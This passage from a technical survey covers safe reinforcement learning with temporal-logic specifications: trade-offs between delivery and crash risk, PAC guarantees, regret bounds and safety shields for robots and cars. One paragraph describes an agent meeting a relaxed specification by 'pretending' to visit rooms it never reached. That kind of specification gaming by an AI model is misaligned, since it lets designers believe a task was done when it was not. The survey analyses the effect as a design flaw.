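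Roy and Huang measured the same problem in their experiments. A faster version of their method, which could stop after comparing its guess with only three rivals, produced 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. They tested each formula on random runs. Sixty tests exposed only 3 of the 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that passed disagreed with the right one on at most about 0.2% of random runs. An error that rare has an 11% chance of showing up in 60 tests. If the rare runs are the dangerous ones, a formula can agree with almost every example and still omit the safety rule.

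Conditional rules are hard to learn from examples for a similar reason. Runs in which the robot never crashes satisfy "after a crash, stop" by default, so they can't show whether the rule belongs in the formula. Bacchiani measured this vacuous satisfaction. Distinguishing queries have an advantage because the program can construct a run with a crash and request feedback on it.

That works only if the environment allows such a run. The delivery robot stays put after a delivery or a crash, so a run that reaches the goal never contains a crash, and "F goal" and "F goal and G not crash" are true of the same runs. A program that queries only possible runs could therefore return "F goal", which would be consistent with every answer. If the designer later used that formula for a robot that can hit a shelf and keep driving, the formula would permit the collision.

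Designers can also describe a rule in words and have a language model write the formula, but the model can get conditions wrong too. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on one such translator, reports a case where it moved an "if–then" rule outside the "always" operator that should have applied to it. This kind of error can turn "whenever a person is near, slow down" into a rule that applies only at the first step. The robot could then satisfy the formula without slowing down for people it meets later.

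## Trading safety against performance explicitly

Changing the formula is one way to keep the delivery robot off the short route. The designer can also keep both clauses and split the formula into two objectives, the probability of delivering, D, and the probability of crashing, C. The short route has D = 0.95 and C = 0.05, the long route has D = 0.90 and C = 0, and waiting forever has D = 0 and C = 0. The designer then has to decide how to trade D against C. Designers usually weight the two objectives, cap C, rank one objective above the other, or chart the best available trade-offs and have somebody pick one.

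### Weights

With a weight λ on crashes, the robot maximises D − λC, so one crash cancels out λ deliveries. By the earlier calculation of the loss from a crash, the long route scores higher once λ exceeds 1. The original formula corresponds to λ = 0.

Any ordinary learning algorithm can use a weight λ, since the agent gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and −λ for a crash. But the designer has little control over the result. At λ = 0.9 the robot crashes on 5% of its trips, at λ = 1.1 it never crashes, and no weight makes it crash on 2%.

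Some policies are not optimal for any weight λ. Suppose there were also a middle route with D = 0.91 and C = 0.02. It would score higher than the long route only if λ were below 0.5, and higher than the short route only if λ were above 1.33. Yet a designer who wanted a single fixed route with at most a 2% crash risk would choose it.

### A cap on the crash probability

With a cap, the robot delivers as often as it can while keeping C at or below a limit, say 0.02. Of the two original routes, the short one breaks this cap and the long one stays well within it. The best policy mixes them. If the robot takes the short route with probability x and the long route with probability y, it has to

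maximise 0.95x + 0.90y, subject to 0.05x ≤ 0.02 and x + y ≤ 1.

The cap limits x to 0.4, so y is 0.6 and D is 0.38 + 0.54 = 0.92. A robot that always took the same route could deliver with probability at most 0.90.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables. Xuan and Wang, in *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, extend the idea to a pair of LTL formulas. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying one formula, the objective, while satisfying the other, the constraint, with at least a given probability. Both must be "co-safe", another name for guarantee formulas, which a finite run can prove true. "G not crash" is not co-safe, but the delivery robot could use "(not crash) U (goal or stuck)" if a label marks the places where it gets stuck. This formula is true with probability 0.95 on the short route and 1 on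 the long one, so the cap becomes a threshold of 0.98.

The best policy may need memory as well as randomness. In Xuan and Wang's example, an agent must maximise its probability of reaching A while reaching B with probability at least 0.9. It starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, each attempt to reach B succeeds with probability 0.1 and the agent then returns to the room, but going to A is final. The agent should therefore keep trying until it has reached B, then go to A, which requires remembering whether it has reached B. In the second room, both choices are final, so the agent should go to B with probability 0.8 and to A with probability 0.2. This policy reaches B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without randomising, the agent would always have to choose B in the second room, and would reach A with probability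 only 0.5.

To give the policy memory, Xuan and Wang run the environment alongside two automata, one for the objective formula and one for the constraint formula. They prove that the best policy then needs only the current state of the environment and both automata. The agent follows a mixed policy that balances the two formulas until one of them comes true, and then pursues only the other.

The linear program finds the mixed policy. Each variable is the expected number of times the agent takes a given action in a given product state before either formula comes true. For every state, expected departures must equal expected arrivals, counting a start there as an arrival. Both satisfaction probabilities are weighted sums of the variables. Dividing each variable by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there.

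Xuan and Wang tested the method on a grid of 4 × 5 cells. The objective was to visit A and then B, and the constraint was to visit C. On the way to B and C, the agent could slip sideways into barriers that trapped it permanently, so no policy reached C with probability above 0.64. Thresholds up to about 0.21 did not change the policy. Above that, the agent became less likely to complete the objective, and it randomised in only one cell. Each solution took about 0.002 seconds to compute. However, this is a planning method that requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent would have to estimate first.

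### Ranking safety first

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic used a lexicographic order on their grid, which puts safety before performance. Under such an order, the robot takes the long route only because that route never crashes. If the route led to a crash even once in 1,000 trips, the robot would wait forever. A robot that instead traded safety against performance using a weight λ would still take the long route for any λ between about 1 and 900.

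*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of learning algorithms for such rankings. The value-based family learns a separate value for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose value on the top objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filters those the same way on the next objective, and so on. The tolerance is needed because learned estimates rarely tie exactly.

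It also gets the robot moving. With τ = 0.002, a crash risk of one in 1,000 counts as a tie with waiting, so the robot takes the long route. The 5% crash risk still rules out the short one. But the proof that the algorithm learns the exact ranking requires τ to be smaller than any difference between the values of two actions (presumably excluding exact ties, since otherwise the second objective would never matter). Here τ would have to be below 0.001, so the robot would wait forever.

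For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss on the top objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.2, a hundred times the tolerance. The bound is larger than the tolerance because losses can add up over many decisions. For example, a robot that passes 20 junctions, each with a shortcut that adds a crash risk of 0.001, will take every shortcut and end up with a total risk of about 2%.

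The policy-based algorithms adjust the policy directly. They improve the second objective, but whenever the first objective falls more than τ below the level it had already reached, they automatically increase its weight. All these updates run at the same time, at different speeds. On random problems with up to 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained learners in three environments, with ten runs each:

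- In a balancing task where the cart had to stay in a safe region, all the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The value-based one earned about as much reward as learners that ignored safety.
- In a large grid with unsafe squares and random slips, the value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward at all. The policy-based algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained learners and earned more reward.
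- At a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car driving at random, but still learned to collect more reward for reaching its destination.

The researchers say the agent fails gracefully in the junction experiment, because it makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. In a real car this would be dangerous, since the agent gets better at reaching its destination but no better at avoiding collisions. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

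The ω-regular reward machines of Hahn and colleagues, introduced in the section on automata, rank a formula above a discounted reward. Their learning method replaces this ranking with a weighted sum. Each run has two phases. In the first, the agent collects ordinary rewards, and at each step the run moves to the second phase with probability 1 − γ, which has the same effect as discounting. In the second, only the formula counts. The run follows the random-ending method described earlier, with parameter ζ, and the agent receives a reward f when an accepting transition ends the run. The expected total is roughly the discounted reward plus f times the satisfaction probability.

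A large enough f makes the ranking strict, but the threshold depends on the environment. Suppose the delivery robot's formula is "G not crash", a delivery earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the long route crashes once in 1,000 trips. After discounting for travel time, the reward is about 0.90 on the short route and 0.74 on the long one. If ζ is close enough to 1, the robot takes the short route when f is below about 3.4, takes the long route when f is between 3.4 and about 740, and waits when f is above 740, because the ranking is then strict.

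Hahn and colleagues used f = 10 for six of their nine test problems, 100 for two, and 500 for one that had only six states. They checked the learned values against an exact calculation. A user who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't do that.

### The Pareto front

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Together, the results of these policies form the Pareto front. The delivery robot's front is the straight line between its two routes,

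D = 0.90 + C, for C from 0 to 0.05.

Each point between the ends of the Pareto front is a mix of the routes, and the capped policy is the point at C = 0.02. Waiting is not on the front because the long route is equally safe and delivers more.

If the long route crashed once in 1,000 trips, the front would rise steeply from waiting to the long route, then gently to the short one. Each extra crash would bring 900 extra deliveries on the steep part and about one on the gentle part. A designer who saw this would be unlikely to choose waiting, but a strict ranking selects it automatically. The table shows how the same small change affects the other methods.

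| Method | Policy with the original routes | Deliveries per 1,000 trips | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Policy if the long route crashed once in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | Short route | 950 | 50 | Short route |
| Weight, λ = 2 | Long route | 900 | 0 | Long route |
| Cap, C ≤ 0.02 | Short route 40% of the time, otherwise long | 920 | 20 | Short route 39% of the time, otherwise long |
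| Ranking, safety first | Long route | 900 | 0 | Wait forever |

In *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska compute the Pareto front between the probability of success and the penalty for breaking rules. In their example, a robot must carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or entering the bedroom. The direct route is partly blocked, so the robot gets through with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. If it goes through the bedroom, it always delivers the dishes intact.

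The user assigns a cost to each kind of violation. Treating the bedroom as part of the common room costs 1, and treating the common room as the kitchen costs 10. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 at no cost, and the bedroom route succeeds with probability 1 at a cost of 1. The robot can also stay where it is, which succeeds with probability 1 at a cost of 10, but only because the common room is treated as the kitchen. The user sees all the options and, in this case, picks the bedroom route.

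### Formulas that no policy can satisfy

When clauses conflict outright, like the race car's speed and steering rules, maximising the satisfaction probability gives the agent no guidance. A designer can either repair the formula or let the agent violate it and incur a penalty. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) penalise violations using a relaxed product MDP in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published the journal version under the same title.

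In an ordinary product, the automaton reads the true label of the environment state. In the relaxed product, the agent chooses the label that the automaton reads, along with its own movement. If the true label would not have allowed the automaton's move, the agent pays a violation cost c, which is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to allow it. The reward for a step is

Λ − βc,

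where Λ is a fixed reward for reaching an accepting state (and 0 otherwise), and β is a weight.

Suppose a robot must keep returning to rooms a and b, but b is locked. The ordinary product accepts no run. In the relaxed product, the robot can visit a, be treated as if it were in b, and go back to a. Treating it as in b changes one fact, which adds to the violation cost. Cai and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, an optimal policy satisfies the relaxed acceptance condition. Their second priority is to keep the violation cost low.

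The first priority has little effect by itself, because the agent can always satisfy the relaxed condition by pretending. Only the violation cost discourages this, so β has to be high enough to make the agent pursue the real task. For example, if Λ is 10 and β is 4, a pretended visit still earns a net reward of 6 in a single step, and the agent may prefer that to a long walk to the real room. Cai and colleagues recommend a high β. They used Λ = 10 and β from 4 to 8, and the paths they show visit the places the robot can reach.

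In one test, a robot on a grid of 25 cells had to keep visiting three bases and a supply station. Obstacles could appear around one of the bases. The robot risked visiting that base when obstacles were unlikely and skipped it when they were likely. This seems sensible, but the level of risk at which the robot switches follows from β, Λ and the discount factor, and nobody chose it.

In another test, a robot had to keep servicing six rooms of a simulated office and stay out of a seventh. With two doors closed, it serviced the rooms that were still open. Even with every door open, the probability of satisfying the original formula was 0, because the robot sometimes moved to the wrong place and could enter the forbidden room from one of the corridors by mistake. Entering that room adds as much to the violation cost as missing a visit, since each requires changing one fact.

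Cai and colleagues suggest using a separate, unrelaxed automaton for hard requirements. In this office, a robot that could never enter the forbidden room would eventually have to stop visiting at least one of the other rooms. The designer would have to decide whether keeping the robot out of the forbidden room is worth that loss.

The guarantee of least violation is also hard to extend to learning with several objectives. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) calls this an open problem and avoids it by reducing the task to a single objective. A path planner first finds a route with the least violation, and the agent then learns to follow it. The paper tests this method on a simulated car and a quadrotor drone.

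### Driving rules that conflict

STL makes it possible to relax a rule by a measured amount. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) applies this to self-driving cars. Its controller repeatedly plans the next 2 seconds with a model of the car's motion, and doesn't learn. If no plan satisfies all the rules, such a controller typically stops the car. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin.

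The designer divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. Each negotiable rule i gets a relaxation δᵢ of at least 0, and its robustness ρᵢ may fall as low as −δᵢ. In the first stage, the controller finds the plan that satisfies every non-negotiable rule with the smallest total relaxation, δ₁ + δ₂ + …, of the negotiable ones.

Several plans can share this minimum. Suppose a car should keep 2 metres from a pedestrian on one side and 2 metres from an ambulance on the other, but there are only 3 metres to divide between them. The total relaxation is 1 metre whether the car takes it all from the pedestrian's clearance, all from the ambulance's, or half from each.

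The second stage therefore compares the consequences. The controller may exceed the minimum relaxation by a fixed amount, and it calculates a separate risk for each road user:

risk = probability of a collision × severity × vulnerability.

The method estimates the probability of a collision from random variations in the other road user's speed, and its severity from the masses and the speed at impact. Vulnerability is about 0.91 for a pedestrian, 0.40 for a car and 0.30 for an ambulance. To approximate the Pareto front, the method minimises one risk at a time with caps on the others, repeats this for many combinations of caps, and discards any plan if another is no worse on every risk and better on at least one. It then picks the remaining plan closest to what the normal controller would have done.

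Wu and Lyu tested this in two simulated scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian steps into a junction while an ambulance approaches the car from behind. The selected plan was a gradual left turn with smooth braking. In the second, an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind while the car waits at a red light. The first stage alone moved the car slightly into the emergency lane, which kept the rule violation small but left the car exposed. With the second stage added, the car accelerated further into that lane and escaped sooner.

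These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. How the rules are classified also matters a great deal. In both scenarios, the only non-negotiable rule was to stay within the drivable area, so the 2-metre distance from the pedestrian was negotiable.

### Who chooses, and what they can't see

The engineer who sets up the training often picks the weight, the cap or the ranking, while the people near the robot bear much of the risk. Whoever makes the choice foresees only some of its effects.

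The weight λ sets the exchange rate between performance and safety, but the crash rate also depends on which routes exist. With λ = 2, the delivery robot never crashes. If the long route closes, it takes the short route, because that scores 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 and waiting scores 0. Its crash rate rises to 5%, although the weight is unchanged.

A cap limits the crash rate but not how much performance is lost to meet it. If the long route closes, a robot with a 2% cap can take the short route on only 40% of its trips and has to wait on the others, so D drops from 0.92 to 0.38. The cap also applies only to the average over the robot's random choices. When the robot takes the short route, the crash risk is 5%, so a person standing in the narrow passage faces two and a half times the capped risk.

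A ranking requires no numbers from the designer, which may be its main attraction. Skalse and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows in advance how much safety is achievable. But a practical algorithm still needs a number, either a tolerance or a reward term such as f. These look like technical settings, so a programmer may choose them without realising that they determine whether the robot drives or waits.

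A Pareto front shows the crash rate and how much performance must be given up to lower it, but it covers only the objectives that somebody chose to measure. The delivery robot's front doesn't show energy use or who gets hurt in a crash. Wu and Lyu separate the risks to different road users, but while the car is moving, the software picks from their front without a person's input. It follows a rule of staying close to the normal controller to choose between, say, more risk to the pedestrian and more to the ambulance.

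All these calculations also assume the probabilities are known. If the short route's true crash risk were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the robot that takes it 40% of the time would crash on 3.2% of its trips, above its 2% cap.

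## What can be guaranteed from a finite number of trials

A learning agent has to estimate from trials the delivery and crash probabilities that the previous section took as given. A designer will want to know how many trials are enough, and the standard way to guarantee this is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

### What the guarantee promises

The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee for a formula if, after a bounded number N of sampled transitions, it outputs a policy π for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

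satisfaction probability of π ≥ best achievable satisfaction probability − ε.

Yang and colleagues let N depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. N may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them, so the same N has to work in every environment of a given size.

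Suppose the delivery robot's designer chooses ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.1, and knows that every run is decided within 20 steps. The robot can then try each route many times and keep the one that delivers more often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives about 4,600 trials per route as enough. With probability at least 0.9, both estimated delivery rates are within 0.02 of the true rates, and the robot correctly picks the short route. The guarantee only compares the robot's policy with the best achievable one, so the robot meets it even though it crashes on 5% of its trips.

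Suppose the designer doesn't know how long a run can take, and a stuck robot in fact has a one-in-a-million chance per step of freeing itself, after which it delivers. The long route now eventually delivers with probability 1 and never crashes, so the short route is 0.05 below the best policy. In 4,600 trials of the long route, the robot gets stuck about 460 times. If it waits 1,000 steps each time, there is a 63% chance that it never escapes in any trial, in which case it will probably choose the short route by mistake. Waiting longer would help here, but for any fixed waiting time, the same problem arises if escapes are rare enough.

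### Two environments that look the same

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem. A PAC guarantee exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finite-horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. That excludes "F goal", "G not crash" and the delivery robot's whole formula.

The proof idea uses two small environments, each with a starting state g and two states, h and q, that the agent can never leave. In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment is the same with the actions swapped. The formula is "F h". An agent that always takes the action that can lead to h satisfies the formula with probability 1, and one that always takes the other action satisfies it with probability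 0.

Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it has no clue which environment it is in. It can guess, and will be wrong half the time. Picking an action at random at every step doesn't help, since the agent then reaches h with probability 1/2 in both environments, which is far from optimal in either. N attempts all miss the telling transition with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so in at least one of the environments the algorithm fails with probability at least half of that. A PAC guarantee needs this to be at most δ, which gives

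N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the agent misses the transition with probability 37%, so it fails at least 18% of the time in one of the environments. To keep the failure probability within δ = 0.1, it needs at least 1,609 samples, or about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any N the designer fixes in advance is too small for some p, even if the agent can start each trial from any state.

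"Always avoid" fails for the same reason as "eventually reach". Every policy eventually leaves g, so a run avoids q forever exactly when it reaches h. "G not q" and "F h" therefore have the same satisfaction probability under every policy here. Alur and colleagues proved the impossibility for safety and reachability formulas at about the same time.

For other formulas that are not finite-horizon, Yang and colleagues look for a sequence of labels that can repeat any number of times and still be followed by a continuation that changes whether the formula is true. They then label larger versions of the two environments with this sequence and its continuation, so that satisfying the formula again depends on picking the right action. The formula "a and X a" has no such sequence, because nothing after the second step can change whether it is true.

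In 2021 Yang and colleagues also tested the learning algorithms of the time on "F h", with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. With the two-discount-factor method, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum rose towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but this took many more samples when p was small. The other algorithms behaved similarly. Later algorithms have stronger guarantees only because they use extra information or guarantee something different.

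### Knowing more about the environment

The most direct extra information is p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01, an existing transition has less than a 1% chance of staying unseen in 459 samples of the relevant action. The agent can therefore work out which transitions are possible, find the accepting end components, and then learn how best to reach them. Brázdil and others used p_min this way in 2014, as did Ashok and others in 2019. The 2019 algorithm can also stop at a time limit and return whatever error bound it has reached, which may be as large as 1.

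Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, base their guarantee on a time instead of a probability. Under a memoryless policy on the product, every run eventually settles in a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps needed for a run under any such policy to visit every state in its set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. A run of T steps is therefore usually enough to tell what would happen if it continued forever.

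Their algorithm, ω-PAC, builds a model of the product MDP as it goes:

1. If the agent has tried an action fewer than k times in some state, the model treats that action as leading to certain success.
2. The algorithm computes the best policy in this model, runs it for T steps and updates the model.
3. It stops once the agent has tried every action k times in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

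The optimistic assumption in the first step leads the agent to explore whatever it hasn't yet explored. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of samples grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and could fall into a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives a k of about 71 million, which guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. The algorithm took about 40 minutes. Every policy the researchers observed was optimal, and in a second test a much smaller k was usually enough, so the bound seems very loose.

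The user also has to know T. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T in terms of the smallest probability, p_min. For this grid, p_min is 0.2 and the upper bound is about 22 billion steps, while T is 19 steps. The sample bound grows with the cube of T, so the upper bound on T is no help in practice.

### Limiting how long success may take

In *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) ask the user for a preference instead of a fact about the environment. The preference is a limit ℓ on a policy's expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target, counting runs that never reach it as 0. For the original delivery robot, this distance is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 on the short route and 0.90 × 20 = 18 on the long one. The algorithm learns a policy that is near-optimal among those with a distance of at most ℓ.

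If some optimal policy is within the limit, this is the ordinary PAC guarantee. If not, the agent may miss a better but slower policy. With one-in-a-million escapes, the long route has a distance of about 100,000, so with ℓ = 100 the short route is practically the best policy that the guarantee covers. Many designers would accept that, since a package that arrives after a million steps is of little use, but the limit also excludes the only route without crashes.

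Svoboda and colleagues proved that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to ℓ, even if the agent knows which states can follow which (though not which action leads where). Distances can be very large even in small environments. In a chain of 11 states where each step forward succeeds with probability 0.1 and each failure sends the agent back to the start, the distance exceeds 10 billion.

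*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to two players, and its proof makes clear why a distance helps. If the average distance is at most L, runs rarely take much longer than L steps to reach the target. Cutting every run off after

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps therefore changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. For L = 18 and ε = 0.04, H is 950. "Eventually" has become "within 950 steps", which is a finite-horizon formula. The robot really needs only 20 steps, but nobody can know that from the average alone.

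An algorithm can work without p_min, T and ℓ if its only guarantee is that it will be optimal from some unknown point onwards, as with the staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues. The designer then doesn't know when to stop training.

### Counting the losses during training

Another approach is to bound the total loss over the whole of training. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the regret after K episodes as

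R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K),

where v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k. In the original delivery example, an episode in which the robot chooses the long route adds 0.05, and one in which it waits adds 0.95. An algorithm is "regret-free" if the average, R(K)/K, goes to 0. Theirs is the first for LTL, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of K, so four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average loss.

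The algorithm needs p_min and an environment that it can restart. It first finds out which transitions are possible. This lets it reduce any LTL formula to the task of reaching a good set of states while avoiding a bad one. In each episode, it estimates a range of plausible transition probabilities from the data, picks the most favourable ones and follows the best policy for them. The episode ends at the good set or at a deadline. If the agent enters a bad state before then, it goes back to the start.

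In a test on a 6 × 6 grid, where the algorithm was given the possible transitions, the average regret dropped within the first few episodes. On a 4 × 4 grid, the algorithm improved much faster than ω-PAC, probably because ω-PAC doesn't use any samples until it has collected k of them. The theoretical bound is again far more pessimistic. For the 6 × 6 grid and δ = 0.1, the bound on the average loss falls below 0.1 only after more than 3 billion episodes.

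The designer also can't tell from an average which policy to use. If the average loss over 1,000 episodes is 0.05, the robot may have taken the long route every time, or it may have waited in about 53 episodes and taken the short route in the rest. Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may keep producing bad policies forever, as long as they become rare enough. Low regret doesn't make training safe, either. A robot that takes the short route from the first episode has no regret, but it crashes about 50 times in 1,000 episodes.

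### Planning with a belief about the environment

The algorithms with guarantees need far more data than practical learners use. By contrast, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) gives no bound on the number of episodes. Its agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, and updates it after every step. On a grid, the belief depends on counts of what followed each action.

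To choose an action, the agent simulates many possible futures. Each simulation draws one set of transition probabilities from the belief and tracks the automaton state, so the agent can plan for the later stages of the task. A simulation stops early if the automaton can no longer accept. Because the belief is part of the state, the agent can also consider what it would learn from an action.

Hau and Abate compared this with a similar method that learns without a model, on a slippery grid of 100 cells.

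| Task | With belief | Without model | Training episodes (with belief / without model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 99.3% success | 98.1% success | 200 / 200 |
| Two goals in order, avoiding a region | 99.4% success | 96.8% success | 75 / 125 |
| Three goals in order | 99.8% success | 99.5% success | 75 / 125 |
| Two goals, over and over | 4.5 rounds | 3.9 rounds | 300 / 400 |

On two cart-pole tasks, both methods reached the maximum score, but the new one needed about 30% fewer episodes. The new method depends heavily on tracking the formula during planning, since a standard planner that leaves out the automaton state succeeded in only 7.8% of runs on the three-goal task.

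The researchers also tried a cautious version. When the model predicts too high a chance that the chosen action will immediately violate the formula, the agent takes its second choice instead. Over 40 training episodes on the task with a forbidden region, this cut the average number of violations by 13%, from 21.5 to 18.7. The agent still violated the formula in almost half of its training episodes. It looks only one step ahead and doesn't check whether the second choice is any safer.

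### Formulas that expire

A designer can also change what the formula means. Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL (GLTL), which gives every temporal operator a random time limit. The limit expires with probability 1 − μ at each step, so it lasts 1/(1 − μ) steps on average. "Always safe" then means "safe until the limit", and "eventually" means "before the limit".

Take the robot on a ledge from the section on rewards, with a risk r of falling at each step. Under plain LTL, its satisfaction probability jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as r is above 0, and no finite number of trials can show that r is exactly 0. Under GLTL, the satisfaction probability is about

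(1 − μ) / (1 − μ + r),

which changes smoothly with r. An error of x in the estimated risk changes it by at most x/(1 − μ), so a good enough estimate leads to a nearly optimal policy. In 2023 Alur, Bastani and others proved a PAC guarantee for another discounted version of LTL.

The drawback is that delay matters again. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step, the dangerous short route from the same section scores higher than the safer long one, as it did under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99. The time limit is at least visible in the formula, where a designer can question it.

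### "Always" or "for the next 1,000 steps"

The table compares three safety requirements for the robot on the ledge. The random limit lasts 1,000 steps on average.

| Risk of falling per step | Always | For the next 1,000 steps | Until a random limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.500 |

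If every available policy carries some risk at every step, they all score 0 on "always", and the agent has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a million to one in a thousand. The 1,000-step version gives the safer policy a higher score, and a learner can have a PAC guarantee for it without knowing p_min. It is probably the better formula for training most real robots.

Written in LTL, a requirement with a fixed horizon of 1,000 steps is a conjunction of 1,000 terms, and the automaton has to count the steps, which can make the product about 1,000 times larger. A random limit avoids the counting. The fixed horizon also doesn't restrict what the robot does afterwards, so a policy that drives off the ledge at step 1,001 still fully satisfies the specification. A designer can prevent this by also requiring the robot to end somewhere it can safely stay, such as its charger.

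For tasks with a goal, the choice of horizon can accidentally decide the conflict between safety and performance. If the original delivery robot has 20 steps, the short route scores 0.95 and the long route, which avoids crashes, scores 0.90. If it has 10 steps, the long route scores 0 because the robot can't finish it in time, so the horizon rules out the long route even if the designer wanted the robot to avoid crashes.

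The horizon should also match how long the robot will be in use. A robot that stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability 0.999, and restarts under the same conditions each time, has only a 37% chance of staying safe for a million steps. A 99% chance would require a probability of about 0.99999 for each 1,000 steps, and a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01 is far too coarse to establish that.

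## Enforcing and checking a probability of safety

A PAC guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot crashes during or after training. If engineers have a model of the environment, they can enforce such a limit with a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Without a model, they can start from a safe controller and let the agent depart from it only slightly, or they can test the finished policy on many runs.

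### Working backwards from a crash

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Computing its shield takes three steps:

1. Software turns the safety part of the task into an automaton that enters a trap state on a violation.
2. It combines the automaton with a model of the environment, as in a product MDP. Every combined state that contains the trap is unsafe.
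3. It works backwards from the unsafe states to find all the states from which a violation may become unavoidable.

The model only needs to cover what matters for safety, so the drone's model can leave out the temperature and the delivery address. This makes it much smaller, and the most advanced methods can handle environments with billions of states.

The worst-case version of a shield assumes that the environment will always respond in the most harmful way possible. In one example, a drone flies over a grid in a south-west wind that may push it one cell off course. In one cell near a building, the wind could blow the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east, so the software marks that cell as dangerous. It then marks every cell where every available action could lead to a cell that is unsafe or already marked, and repeats this until there are no more cells to mark. The running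 time grows linearly with the size of the model.

The shield permits an action if and only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, so a drone that starts in an unmarked state never crashes, even in training, if the model is right. The delivery robot could crash on the short route, so this shield blocks that route and permits the long route and waiting.

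A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement is easier to add to existing software, but the learning algorithm must then credit the reward to the action the drone actually took.

In one simulation, Könighofer and colleagues modelled a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and learned to make deliveries in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it had collisions while learning. An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid collisions by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

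### Permitting a small risk

A worst-case shield blocks any action that could lead to a crash, however unlikely, so it may block almost everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that permit some risk. In tests on Pac-Man and service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn than unshielded ones. The shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. If the safest action has no risk, as at the delivery robot's start, the shield still blocks every risky one.

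The version that Könighofer and colleagues describe in 2025 uses a fixed threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. Let xₖ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x₀(s) is 0 and

xₖ(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ T(s, a)(s′) × xₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk of a particular action is the same sum for that action, with k = h. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most ε. In other words, it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after this action, and checks the probability of a violation within h steps. If no action passes, a fallback rule applies, such as landing or taking the safest action.

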